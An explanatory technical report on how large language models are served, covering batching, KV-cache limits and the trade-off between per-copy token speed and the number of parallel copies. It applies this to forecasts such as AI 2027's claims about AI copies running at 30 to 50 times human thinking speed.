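# Serial speed versus number of parallel copies when serving large language models

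## How a language model serves many users at once

A large language model is a program that reads text and continues it one token at a time. A token is the model's unit of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. Companies that offer such models run them on racks of specialised chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and each rack works on many requests at once. With the same chips and model, the operator can give many users a slow stream of text each, or a few users a fast one. The operator does this by dividing the work differently, and above all by changing how many requests the chips handle together.

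Generating text faster for each user reduces a GPU's total output. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark of AI chips, and its *InferenceX Articles* describe one configuration in which raising each user's stream from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Each stream ran about ten times faster, but the GPU produced only about a thirtieth as much text, so the number of streams per GPU fell by a factor of about 300.

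A claim about how fast an AI can think is incomplete unless it also states how many copies, or separate streams of work, run at that speed. Some forecasts give both. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) expects a leading company to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Whether a given set of chips can reach a particular speed with a particular number of copies depends on how the server runs the model.

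### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user sends a document of 4,096 tokens with a question at the end. The server first runs the whole input through the model, a phase called prefill. Because all the input tokens are already available, the chips can process them in parallel, as one large matrix calculation that keeps their arithmetic units busy. Prefill produces the first token of the answer. It also fills the KV cache, which stores "keys" and "values" for every token so far. The model's attention mechanism uses these to look back at earlier text without reprocessing it.

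In *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*, Anwar and Keshvadi (2026) calculate that the cache for a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 MiB in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model with 8 billion weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). For each token, each of the model's 32 layers stores a key and a value for each of 8 attention heads. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes two bytes. That makes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB, per token.

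Decode produces the rest of the answer. At each decode step, the chips run the latest token through every layer and produce one more token, whose keys and values join the cache. The chips must read the model's weights and the request's entire KV cache from memory at every step. The arithmetic for a single token takes little time compared with this reading, so decode speed is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second a chip can read from its memory.

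Decode is serial because each new token depends on all the tokens before it. *AlignedServe* (2026) notes this dependence in explaining why decode uses chips so poorly. The step that produces token 200 cannot start until token 199 is finished, so a server cannot write two halves of one answer at the same time, however many chips it has. It can at best shorten each step or get more than one token from a step through speculative decoding, in which a drafter that needs little compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a work-in-progress draft, restricts the usual speed measures to models that write token by token and notes that diffusion models, which work differently, need other terms.

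Agents, which work through long tasks by calling tools and reading the results, repeat this cycle many times. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the server keeps the KV cache of the session so far and prefills only the newly added tokens. This saves a lot of prefill work, but under ordinary attention decode still reads the whole history at every step. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a review, finds that at long context the cache rivals or exceeds the weights in size. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache of one session reaches 16 GB, the size of the weights, at about 120,000 tokens.

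### Why the chips work on many requests together

If the chips served one request at a time, they would have to read the model's weights again for every token. Because the weights are the same for every user, the server processes many requests in the same step. It reads each block of weights once, applies it to the latest token of every request, and produces one new token for each. The requests processed together form a batch, and their number is the batch size.

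Anwar and Keshvadi's example shows how much this saves. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA L4, a modest GPU with 24 GB of memory. The weights leave at most 8 GB for caches, enough for 15 requests of 4,096 tokens. With one request, the GPU reads about 16.5 GB per step and produces one token. With 15 requests, it reads about 24 GB and produces 15 tokens, or 1.6 GB per token. If only memory reads took time, each step would last about 45 per cent longer, and the GPU would produce about ten times as much text in the same time. The gain is bigger on large systems. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX, said in a blackboard lecture on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Reiner Pope*) that serving without batching can cost a thousand times more.

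The saving applies only to the weights, because every request has its own KV cache and a bigger batch means more caches to read. Requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its agents, are a partial exception, because the server can store the shared part once. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that the L4 would have room for 139 requests instead of 15 if 90 per cent of each prompt were shared.

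Memory and computing speed both limit the useful size of a batch. *Simulate Before You Scale* (2026) describes how, when the caches fill the memory, the server interrupts some running requests to free their space and later has to recompute or reload the discarded data. Past a certain batch size, the calculations also take longer than reading from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that adding requests beyond this point slows every request without increasing total output.

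The balance also depends on the model's design. Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many blocks called experts. A small router picks a few experts for each token, so the model uses only a fraction of its weights at a time. DeepSeek V3, in Pope's example, uses about 37 billion of its roughly 700 billion weights for each token. This reduces memory traffic as well as arithmetic for a request running alone. SemiAnalysis estimates that GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights, reads about 21 GB per token at a batch size of one, while the full set of weights at the same 4-bit precision would fill about 370 GB. In a large batch, though, different requests use different experts, so the chips read nearly all the weights at each step. A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs a larger batch to keep the reading per request small.

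Requests arrive at different times, and servers no longer wait for a group to form. Under continuous batching, which Hugging Face's *Continuous batching architecture* documents, the scheduler checks at every step for finished requests and gives their places to waiting ones. Pope compares this to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one waits 20 milliseconds for the next, which hardly matters, but users get slower responses when batches are fuller because each batch takes longer to process.

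All requests in a batch share one pass through the model, so prefill for a long new prompt delays the answers already in progress. Operators either split the prefill into chunks and run them between decode steps, or give prefill its own servers. Those servers also use chips, which affects the count of copies. For these split set-ups, the SemiAnalysis benchmark dashboard reports output per decode chip, so multiplying that figure by all 1,000 chips in a fleet that includes both prefill and decode chips would give too many copies.

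### Copies and instances

An instance is one loaded set of weights together with the chips that hold it. A copy is one running stream of work, with its own context and KV cache. In practice, an instance serves a batch of copies at once, so running a million copies of an AI does not require a million duplicates of the model. Dean also counts copies by multiplying the number of instances by the batch size.

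If a model occupies 8 chips, 1,000 chips can hold 125 instances, which run 8,000 copies at a batch size of 64. An operator who wants faster copies can cut the batch size to 16, which leaves 2,000 copies. Also spreading each instance over 40 chips may shorten the steps further, but then only 25 instances fit and the number of copies drops to 400.

### Speed, throughput and the number of copies

Serial speed is the number of output tokens per second that one copy receives. SemiAnalysis calls it interactivity, and NVIDIA's *Metrics*, a guide to the company's benchmarking tool, has a close relative called tokens per second per user. Serial speed is the inverse of the time between tokens, so a step of 50 milliseconds that yields one token gives 20 tokens per second. Throughput is the number of tokens per second summed over all copies, usually stated per chip. Since the total is just the sum of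 what the copies receive, the average speed fixes how many there are:

**copies actively writing = output throughput ÷ serial speed**

In Pope's round numbers, a system advances 2,000 sequences at once and completes about 64 steps per second, which makes 128,000 tokens per second. The number of copies is this throughput divided by the speed of each copy, so doubling the speed would leave 1,000 copies if throughput held steady. But throughput generally falls as speed rises, because faster settings use smaller batches and each reading of the weights then produces fewer tokens. The higher speed and the lower throughput both reduce the number of copies, which is why a tenfold gain in speed reduced it by a factor of 300.

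Dividing throughput by serial speed gives the number of copies only if throughput counts output tokens alone, and published totals often include input. According to Epoch AI, Google's reported 1.2 billion tokens per second very likely counts both. With eight input tokens for every output token, only about 130 million of those would be output, and dividing the full total by serial speed would give nine times the correct number of copies. If input makes up the same share of tokens at two settings, it cancels out of the ratio between them, so the 300-fold fall holds whichever tokens SemiAnalysis counted.

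Measured speed also depends on whether it includes the wait before the first output token. This wait, called time to first token, starts when a user submits a request and covers queueing, prefill and network delay. NVIDIA includes it by computing tokens per second per user as the length of the answer divided by the total time the request took. Suppose each request in Pope's system waits 2 seconds and then receives 1,000 tokens at 64 per second. Writing takes 15.6 seconds and the whole request takes 17.6, so NVIDIA's measure gives about 57 tokens per second. Dividing the system's total of 128,000 tokens per second by 57 gives roughly 2,250 copies, compared with 2,000 at 64 tokens per second. The extra 250 are requests still in the queue or in prefill, which occupy the system but write nothing yet.

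Time to first token is also a poor measure of serial speed, because it can rise sharply when a server is slightly overloaded. Anwar and Keshvadi compared two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, near the limit of their capacity and with the same prefill setting. The programs' throughput differed by only 4.6 per cent, but their median times to first token differed by a factor of 12.3, because the slower program could not quite keep up with incoming requests and its queue kept growing.

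An agent waiting for a tool or a person to respond has an open session but generates no tokens. If agents generate tokens half the time, a system with 2,000 copies generating at once can support around 4,000 open sessions, provided it can store the idle sessions' caches. A forecast of the number of "AI workers" could therefore mean either all open sessions or only the copies generating tokens at a given moment.

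### From a claimed speed to a number of copies

Testing a claim about fast AI copies takes a few steps, and their order matters:

1. Set the target speed. "Thirty times faster than a human" has to become a number of tokens per second, and that depends on how fast one takes a human to think.
2. Count the copies that a fixed set of chips can run at its cheapest setting, with large batches and slow streams.
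3. Buy speed. Smaller batches, more chips per instance, speculative decoding and specialised hardware all raise the speed of a copy, and each has its own price in copies.
4. Check the result against measurements on real systems, since simple calculations from memory bandwidth leave out delays that matter most at high speed.
5. Judge the claim by asking whether one serving set-up can deliver the stated speed and the stated number of copies at the same time.

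## Converting a multiple of human speed into tokens per second

Converting "50 times human thinking speed" into tokens per second requires knowing how many words per second a person thinks and how many tokens make up a word. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words per second, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. A chart in the scenario itself, *AI 2027*, gives the same figure, so 30 times human speed is 300 words per second.

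At three quarters of a word per token, a word takes roughly 1.3 tokens. With human speed at 10 words per second, 30 times human speed is 390 tokens per second and 50 times is 650. Dean's forecast implies a lower ratio. It describes copies running at 230 tokens per second in early 2027 as around 20 times human speed, which works out at 11.5 tokens per second for a person, or 1.15 tokens per word. That ratio lowers the targets to 345 and 575. The gap may just be rounding, since a true multiple of 18 would bring the ratio back to 1.28. A server should therefore aim for about 350–400 tokens per second to reach 30 times human speed and 575–650 to reach 50 times, and the upper ends are safer.

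Dean's detailed table lists 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of 2027. By this measure, that is 33 to 37 times human speed, less than the 50 times given in the forecast's summary.

### How fast a person thinks

Ten words per second is 600 words per minute, a high rate for a person. *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a forecast from 2023, gives lower rates of about 160 words per minute for speaking, 300 for skilled reading, and 400 for listening, since people can follow speech played at two to three times its normal speed. For thought, it cites a study by Korba, who found that inner speech runs in fragments at about 380 words per minute, equivalent to about 4,200 if the thoughts were expressed in full sentences. The forecast uses 380 because most of the other rates are between 300 and 400.

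The table converts each rate at 1.3 tokens per word. The typing row assumes 50 words per minute, a round number for illustration.

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second for 30 times | Tokens per second for 50 times | Multiple reached by a copy at 390 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing (assumed) | 50 | 33 | 54 | 360 |
| Speaking | 160 | 104 | 173 | 113 |
| Reading | 300 | 195 | 325 | 60 |
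| Inner speech, in fragments | 380 | 247 | 412 | 47 |
| Listening | 400 | 260 | 433 | 45 |
| Thinking, as in *AI 2027* | 600 | 390 | 650 | 30 |
| Inner speech, as full sentences | 4,200 | 2,730 | 4,550 | 4 |

The same copy is 360 times as fast as a typist, but only 4 times as fast as a person's thoughts written out in full. Dean's 430 tokens per second is less than 50 times human speed by the scenario's own measure, but more than 50 times if human speed is 380 words per minute.

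The hard choice in measuring human thinking speed is whether to count the fragments people think in or the full sentences they stand for. A model that reasons in complete sentences uses tokens on words that a person skips, so comparing its sentences with a person's fragments overstates the model's relative speed. That argues for the figure of 4,200 words per minute. But this figure depends heavily on how fully one spells out each fragment, and it implies that a person reasons through the equivalent of a 50,000-word book every 12 minutes, which is hard to reconcile with how long people take to solve problems. A range of 380 to 600 words per minute seems more sensible. On that range, "30 times human thinking speed" means about 250 to 390 tokens per second, and the scenario's yardstick is at the demanding end.

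### Hidden reasoning and wordy models

Before answering, many models write out reasoning that the user never sees. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed logs from 43 developers' daily use of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Hidden reasoning made up 36.8 million (41 per cent) of the 90.1 million tokens that Codex produced. With the same share of hidden reasoning, a copy with a serial speed of 390 tokens per second produces only about 230 tokens per second of answers, code and tool commands.

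The hidden tokens should count when the copy's speed is compared with a human thinking rate, since they are the nearest thing the model has to thought. Comparisons with speaking or typing should exclude them, which lowers the copy's advantage over a person speaking from 113 times to 67.

Wordiness has a similar effect. If one model solves a problem in 20,000 tokens and another needs 40,000, the second must run at twice the serial speed to finish at the same time. *What will GPT 2030 look like* notes that its own comparison has this limitation, since a word from a verbose model accomplishes less than a word of human thought. It adds that the comparison may also understate models' speed advantage, because they are often writing code or referenced arguments, which people produce far more slowly than they think. The forecast uses 1.33 tokens per word but suggests that 1.5 or even 2 would probably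 be more realistic. At 1.5, the targets on the *AI 2027* yardstick rise to 450 and 750 tokens per second, and at 2 they reach 600 and 1,000.

The conversion stops working for a model that does not think in words. *AI 2027* describes an AI called Agent-3 that supplements its written reasoning with "neuralese", feeding its internal vectors back into itself instead of reducing them to text. The scenario puts the content of one token at about 17 bits and suggests that neuralese could carry over a thousand times more per step. Dean's table therefore gives speed in forward passes (runs through the model) per second. One can still compare such a system with a person by how long each takes to finish a piece of work.

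### Token speed and task speed

The forecasts use the number 30 for both the speed of finished work and the speed of thought. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), another supplement to the scenario, defines a "superhuman coder" partly by its ability to finish coding tasks in a thirtieth of the time the company's best engineer needs, though it need not write or think 30 times faster. In a footnote to *AI 2027*, however, the copies behind these coders run at 30 times human *thinking* speed, with the equivalent of about eight copies working inside each coder. The multiple for finishing tasks can be higher or lower than the multiple for thinking.

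An agent might write 20,000 tokens over a task and call a tool 100 times, waiting one second for each result. One second is about the median delay in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, which draws its delays from real tool calls. At 50 tokens per second, the agent spends 400 seconds writing and 100 waiting, for a total of 500. At 500 tokens per second, it spends 40 seconds writing and still waits 100, for a total of 140. Generating tokens ten times faster therefore makes the whole task about 3.6 times faster.

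This is a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)**

In the example, *p* is 0.8 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08), or 3.6. The speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*), which is 5 here, however large *s* becomes. Token speed alone can make a task 30 times faster only if writing accounts for at least 97 per cent of the original time.

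Each tool result also starts a new call to the model, with its own time to first token. *Multi-Objective Scheduling of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Workflows in Cloud Computing* (2026) builds its simulated agents from the same parts: an initial delay, the time to stream the output, and the sum of the tool delays. For an agent that calls the model many times,

**elapsed time = (model calls × time to first token) + (output tokens ÷ serial speed) + total tool time**

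Zhu and colleagues estimate the time to first token in Codex at 3.1 seconds per step. With that wait added to each of the 100 calls, the example takes 810 seconds at 50 tokens per second and 450 at 500, so a tenfold increase in token speed makes it only 1.8 times faster. In real Codex use, the median step produces 184 tokens at a median speed of about 61 tokens per second, which takes 3 seconds, roughly as long as the wait for the first token.

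The length of the tool calls matters even more. In the same logs the median tool call took 0.3 seconds, but a few calls ran for minutes or hours, which raised the mean to 16.8 seconds. If a task made 100 calls of the median length, the tenfold gain in token speed would make it 6.1 times faster, again leaving out the time to first token. With 100 calls of the mean length, the task would be only 1.2 times faster.

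The same calculation can be reversed to convert a claim about task speed into a target serving speed. Suppose the example task takes an engineer two hours. To finish 30 times faster, the agent has 240 seconds. Tools use 100 of them, which leaves 140 seconds to write 20,000 tokens and requires 143 tokens per second. That is only 11 times human thinking speed on the *AI 2027* yardstick. Finishing 50 times faster leaves 44 seconds for writing and requires 455 tokens per second. If every call also has a one-second wait for its first token, finishing 30 times faster requires 500 tokens per second. Finishing 50 times faster becomes impossible at any serial speed, because the tools and waits together take 200 seconds and the deadline is 144.

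### Where agents' time goes

Several groups have measured how agents divide their time between the model and tools, and the split varies a great deal with the work. Agents in the *TraceLab* logs spent 2,783 hours responding to requests, with tools taking 59.8 per cent of that time and the model 41.0 per cent. Calls of more than a minute made up 4 per cent of tool calls but 85 per cent of tool time, and most requests had no such call. The median request took 38 seconds, with a median of 29 seconds for the model and 0.3 for tools. A faster model would therefore speed up a typical short request almost in proportion, but would barely shorten the long requests that take up most of the hours.

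*AgentCgroup* (2026) measured coding agents on 144 tasks and also counted the time to start the agent and its software container. Start-up took 31 to 48 per cent of the total time, the model 40 to 45 per cent and tools 13 to 24 per cent. Running test suites took the most command-line time. An operator can avoid much of the start-up time by keeping containers ready. Excluding start-up, tools took 20 per cent of the time with one model and 35 per cent with the other.

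Agents that look things up spend more of their time in the model. *SPORK* (2026) reports that tools took 16 per cent of elapsed time on a benchmark of business-database tasks (tau2-bench), 19 per cent on one that uses web search (GAIA) and 37 per cent on BrowseComp, where agents also open and read pages. The median tool call on BrowseComp took 1.2 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. Agents that operate a computer through its screen spend the largest share of their time in the model. In *OSWorld-Human* (2025), Agent S2's planning and reflection calls took 76 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the application, because taking a screenshot or clicking a button is quick.

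The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares. For *SPORK* it treats all time outside tools as model time.

| Work measured | Share of time in the model | Speed-up if the model runs ten times faster | Limit at infinite speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily coding (Zhu and colleagues) | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Coding tasks with start-up (*AgentCgroup*) | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7 | 1.7–1.8 |
| Web browsing (*SPORK*) | 63% | 2.3 | 2.7 |
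| Web search (*SPORK*) | 81% | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Database tasks (*SPORK*) | 84% | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| Computer use (*OSWorld-Human*) | 76–96% | 3.2–7.4 | 4.2–25 |

These figures mostly overstate the benefit of faster decoding, because model time includes prefill and queueing, which faster decoding doesn't shorten. But some "tools" are themselves AI agents that do part of the job for the first agent, and faster decoding would shorten those calls too. In *AgentCgroup*, such sub-agents made up 17 per cent of one model's tool time.

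Amdahl's law also assumes that the rest of the work takes as long as before. Agents can shorten it by making several tool calls at once, and Zhu and colleagues see room for this because most steps in their logs made only one call. Operators can also buy faster machines to run tests. Ordinary coding tasks would need changes like these to finish thirty times faster, because the time shares in *TraceLab* limit the speedup from a faster model alone to 1.7 times.

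Waiting for people slows an agent even more than waiting for machines. In *TraceLab*, the model accounted for 3.3 per cent of total session time, which included the hours when a developer was reading, thinking or away from the desk. An agent that must wait for its user after every request gains almost nothing from faster token generation. In forecasts where AI copies manage one another, the copies would avoid this wait but would still have to wait for machines.

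### Builds and experiments

If an agent runs a two-minute build twenty times, the builds take 40 minutes however fast the model generates tokens. Research has longer waits. Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours planning and coding an experiment that then runs for 10 hours. An AI that works 50 times faster does the researcher's part in 48 minutes, but the whole cycle takes 10.8 hours instead of 50, which is only 4.6 times faster. The AI can work on something else while the experiment runs, but it cannot use the result to choose the next experiment until the run ends.

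In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI coders running at 30 times human speed raise the rate of algorithmic progress only fourfold in March 2027. By September, hundreds of thousands of copies, each better at AI research than any human, think at 50 times human speed. Together they multiply the rate of progress by about 50, no more than the speed-up of a single copy, because they are short of computing power for experiments.

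Lifland and Jurkovic used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and found that AI agents in early 2025 finished tasks roughly five times faster than people on average. Their superhuman coder would need to be six times faster still.

### What a speed claim must state

- The human rate in words per minute, and whether it refers to thinking, reading, speaking or typing.
- The number of tokens per word, and whether hidden reasoning counts.
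- Whether the multiple applies to tokens or to finished tasks. For tasks, it must also say which ones, and how long a person takes over them.
- Whether the time includes the wait for the first token, tools, experiments and people.
- The length of the context. In the *TraceLab* logs, Codex's median writing speed fell from about 74 to 55 tokens per second as the input grew from 12,000 to 185,000 tokens.
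- How many copies run at that speed, and on what hardware.

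## Counting the copies a fixed set of chips can run

The number of copies that a set of chips can run at a given speed depends on how long one decode step takes. Memory reads and arithmetic overlap during the step, so the slower of the two sets the pace. A fixed delay comes on top, for things like starting each small program on the chips and passing data between them:

**step time = the larger of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ chip speed), plus the fixed delay**

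*Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses a formula of this kind to find the cheapest way to reach each serial speed. Without speculative decoding, serial speed is one divided by the step time, and throughput is the batch size divided by the step time.

### The critical batch size

This example uses Llama-3.1-8B on a single NVIDIA H100 and leaves out the KV cache and the fixed delay for now. The weights fill 16 GB at two bytes each, and the H100 reads 3.35 TB per second, so reading them takes 4.8 milliseconds. Each copy needs one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations in total. The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second, so a copy's arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds.

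With one copy, the arithmetic units sit idle for nearly the whole step. With 100 copies the arithmetic takes 1.6 milliseconds, which still fits inside the 4.8 that the chip spends reading. Each of the 100 copies therefore gets 208 tokens per second, the same as one copy alone. The two times meet at about 295 copies. This is the critical batch size:

**critical batch size = time to read the weights ÷ arithmetic time per copy**

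Beyond 295 copies, every extra copy lengthens the step. At 590 copies, the arithmetic takes 9.6 milliseconds and each copy drops to 104 tokens per second, while the chip's total output stays at about 61,000 tokens per second. Erdil advises an operator with more than 295 requests to open another instance on other chips. If all the chips are already busy, the operator can add copies only by slowing down the existing ones.

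Model size cancels out of this calculation, because a model with twice as many weights needs twice the reading and twice the arithmetic. That leaves the chip's ratio of operations to bytes. Singh (*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, 2026) puts this ratio at 295 operations per byte for the H100, 281 for the newer B200 and 247 for AMD's MI300X, all with 16-bit arithmetic.

A mixture-of-experts model has a higher critical batch size because each copy computes with only a few of the weights that the chips read. Pope's rule on the Dwarkesh Podcast sets the critical batch size at 300 times the ratio of total to active weights. Pope took this ratio to be 8 for DeepSeek V3, based on the share of experts in use, which gives 2,400 copies. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports 671 billion total weights and 37 billion active, a ratio of 18, which raises the result to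 about 5,400 copies.

Real servers run each copy faster when the batch shrinks, mainly because of the KV cache. On the simple account, by contrast, a batch below the critical size wastes chips without making any copy faster.

### How the KV cache limits copies

Copies share the model's weights, but each has its own cache. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) explains that memory reads therefore limit the speed of attention at any batch size. Doubling either the number of copies or the context length doubles the cache bytes to store and read.

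At 128 KiB per token, a Llama-3.1-8B copy with 8,000 tokens of context needs a cache of about 1.05 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, which after the weights leaves room for 61 such copies, about a fifth of the critical batch size. Running all 61 also slows each copy, because the chip has to read all 80 GB at every step. That takes 24 milliseconds, compared with 4.8 for the weights alone, so each copy generates 42 tokens per second instead of 208.

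The cache therefore sets two limits, one through memory capacity and one through reading time:

**copies that fit = (memory − weights) ÷ (cache bytes per token × context length)**

**copies at a chosen speed = (bandwidth × (step time − fixed delay) − weights) ÷ (cache bytes per token × context length)**

The capacity limit also explains the 20-millisecond schedule in Pope's lecture. Dividing a chip's memory capacity by its bandwidth gives the time needed to read the whole memory once, about 24 milliseconds for the H100 and, in Pope's example, about 15 for NVIDIA's Rubin generation. A step longer than that has little use when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, because the chip has already read every weight and cache it holds.

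Caches also change the critical batch size. Each added copy now brings some reading as well as some arithmetic, so arithmetic catches up more slowly:

**critical batch size with caches = time to read the weights ÷ (arithmetic time per copy − cache-reading time per copy)**

As the context grows, the denominator shrinks and the critical batch size rises. Once reading a copy's cache takes longer than doing its arithmetic, there is no critical batch size, and decode stays limited by memory however many copies run. For Llama-3.1-8B on an H100, this happens at about 400 tokens of context. Singh finds that Llama-3-70B on a B200 is also limited by memory at 128,000 tokens, where even an unlimited batch yields only about 11 operations per byte read and the chip needs 281 to keep its arithmetic units busy.

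### Smaller caches

In the original form of attention, each layer has many heads and stores a separate key and value for each. Model designers have found several ways to store less.

Grouped-query attention lets a group of attention heads share one key and value. Llama-3-70B has 64 heads per layer but stores keys and values for only 8, which makes its cache eight times smaller. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates that the cache for one copy with 128,000 tokens takes 42 GB instead of 336 GB.

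Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses each token's keys and values from all heads into one short list of numbers per layer. DeepSeek V3 stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, for which *KV-LTM* (2026) gives a total of 70,272 bytes per token at two bytes per number, or 35,136 at one byte. The saving depends on the serving software. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a smaller model in the same family, a server that unpacks the list before storing it needs 8.9 times as much memory.

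| Attention | Example | Cache per token | One copy at 8,000 tokens | One copy at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | Llama-3-70B, if built this way | 2,621 KB | 21 GB | 336 GB |
| Grouped-query | Llama-3-70B | 328 KB | 2.6 GB | 42 GB |
| Latent, two bytes per number | DeepSeek V3 | 70 KB | 0.56 GB | 9.0 GB |
| Latent, one byte per number | DeepSeek V3 | 35 KB | 0.28 GB | 4.5 GB |

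Epoch AI estimates that latent attention requires three to four times as much arithmetic in the attention part of decode as the original form. This is usually worthwhile because the arithmetic units have spare capacity during decode.

Linear attention goes further and stops storing an entry for each token. It compresses the whole history into a fixed-size table of numbers that each new token updates. Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and latent attention in the other 24. According to *Kimi K3*, an article by the developers of the SGLang serving program, the model's cache grows by 27 KB per token on each GPU, compared with 105 KB if every layer used latent attention. A context of a million tokens therefore takes about 27 GB per GPU instead of 105 GB.

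A fixed-size table cannot store every fact separately. If a text first places someone in Beijing and later in Shanghai, simple linear attention may return a blend of the two. Kimi K3's version overwrites and fades old entries, and its 24 latent layers still attend to every earlier token. The table also takes up its full space from the start. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) estimates that below about 8,000 tokens, the table is larger than the part of the cache that grows. Linear attention therefore helps agents with long histories far more than it helps short chats.

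Shrinking the cache speeds up generation more when the batch is larger. In Singh's calculations for Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens, cutting the cache from 16 bits per number to 2 makes a single copy only 1.25 times faster, because the chips still spend most of the step reading weights. With 32 copies, the same cut makes each one 4.8 times faster. Such heavy compression can make the answers worse. Sparse attention, where the model reads only the parts of the cache that look relevant, also reduces reading time, but it saves no memory if the server still keeps the whole cache.

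### A worked example: Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's May 2026 model of the world's serving capacity includes a worked example of Kimi K2.6 running on a GB200 NVL72. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier Moonshot model with 1 trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token. At half a byte each, the weights fill 500 GB. The GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 72 NVIDIA GPUs with 13.4 TB of fast memory, a combined bandwidth of 576 TB per second and a peak of 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second. The whole rack forms one instance, so the batch size equals the number of copies per rack. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

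At peak specifications, one decode step needs:

- 0.87 milliseconds to read the weights, for any large batch.
- 0.5 microseconds per copy to read the caches, which hold about 8,500 tokens on average while a copy is writing.
- 0.3 to 0.5 microseconds per copy for the arithmetic of decode. Epoch AI gives the lower figure when it derives this term and the higher one when it adds up the total.

For decode alone, reading takes longer than arithmetic at every batch size. But each request also needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for prefill, which adds 1 microsecond per copy to each step when spread over the request's 1,000 output tokens. The server can do this work in chunks while the memory is busy with decode. In each step, arithmetic then takes 1.5 microseconds per copy, and reading takes 0.87 milliseconds plus 0.5 microseconds per copy. The two times are equal at about 870 copies, or about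 1,090 with the lower figure for decode arithmetic.

Pope's rule gives a much higher answer for the same rack, about 9,800 copies, because it counts only the weights. Including caches raises the critical batch size, as Pope says, but including prefill lowers it by adding arithmetic, and prefill has the larger effect in this example. Prefill matters even more for long inputs because its attention arithmetic grows with the square of the input length. At 25,000 input tokens, Epoch AI's critical batch size falls to 130.

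With 870 copies on a single rack, the step would last 1.3 milliseconds, and each copy would write about 770 tokens per second. That is more than 50 times human speed by the measure used in *AI 2027*, but real racks fall far short of this performance.

### Correcting for real hardware

To measure how far real performance falls short of peak specifications, Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's architecture. The uncorrected formula overestimated performance by a factor of five on average. In the best fit, the chips reached 65 per cent of peak arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. The bandwidth figure is low partly because it also accounts for the time GPUs spend sending data to each other.

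With these corrections, reading the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, reading the caches takes 1.7 microseconds per copy, and the arithmetic, including prefill, takes 2.3 microseconds per copy. At 870 copies, reading takes 4.35 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes only 2 milliseconds. Adding the delay to the reading time gives a step of 9.35 milliseconds, or 107 tokens per second for each copy.

Small batches need one more correction, because the rack can skip experts that no copy is using. If copies choose experts at random, then

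**share of weights read = 1 − (1 − share used by one token)^batch size**

One Kimi K2.6 token uses 3.2 per cent of the weights. By this formula, the rack reads 41 per cent of the weights when running 16 copies, 88 per cent with 64 copies and 96 per cent with 100 copies.

The table applies all of this to requests with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, without speculative decoding.

| Copies per rack | Copies per 1,000 chips | Step time (ms) | Tokens per second per copy | Output tokens per second per rack | Tokens per second per copy at peak specifications |
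|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 5.1 | 196 | 196 | 35,000 |
| 16 | 220 | 6.2 | 161 | 2,600 | 2,800 |
| 64 | 890 | 7.6 | 131 | 8,400 | 1,260 |
| 256 | 3,600 | 8.3 | 120 | 31,000 | 1,000 |
| 870 | 12,000 | 9.4 | 107 | 93,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 28,000 | 11.2 | 89 | 178,000 | 330 |
| 4,500 | 63,000 | 15.4 | 65 | 292,000 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 139,000 | 28.1 | 36 | 356,000 | 67 |

Cutting the number of copies by about 91 per cent, from 10,000 to 870, makes each copy three times faster. Going from 870 copies to one gains only another factor of 1.8, because a step cannot be shorter than the 5-millisecond delay. That delay caps every copy at 200 tokens per second, about half of the 390 needed for 30 times human speed on the *AI 2027* yardstick. Reaching 390 on this rack would take shorter delays or speculative decoding, as well as small batches.

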